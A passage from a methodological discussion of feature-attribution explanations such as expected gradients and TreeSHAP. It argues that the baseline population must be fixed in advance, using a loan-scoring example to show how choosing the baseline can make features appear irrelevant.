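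For expected gradients, their checklist should also include the mean output over the baselines and separate standard error from spread in the variance estimates. It should cover sampling in more detail too. One of their examples, a credit model explained with TreeSHAP and 1,000 reference samples from the training data, reports "exact computation; no sampling error". The calculation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions.

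### Fixing the population before seeing the results

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't disclose the baseline or present their attribution as canonical. Disclosure alone is not enough, though, because someone could try several baseline populations, keep the one that gives the most convenient explanation, and describe it accurately.

In Merrick and Taly's loan example, the attributions depend on which applications serve as baselines. A model gives a rejected application a default score of 0.28. When the baselines are all applications, the credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each get an attribution of 0.00. When the baselines are accepted applications, the same features get 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A lender who wanted to say that income played no part could choose the first population after seeing both results. A reader could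 not detect this from the confidence intervals, which are at most ±0.0007 for either population, or by rerunning the calculation with a new seed.

Before computing any attributions, the user should write down the question, the population, and the rule for excluding rows. If several populations are reasonable, the report should include results for all of them. Groups found by clustering the attributions are useful for exploration, but the data have already influenced which groups were selected. Before relying on such a group, the user should define it by the cases' features or outputs and recompute the attributions with new baselines that fit the definition.
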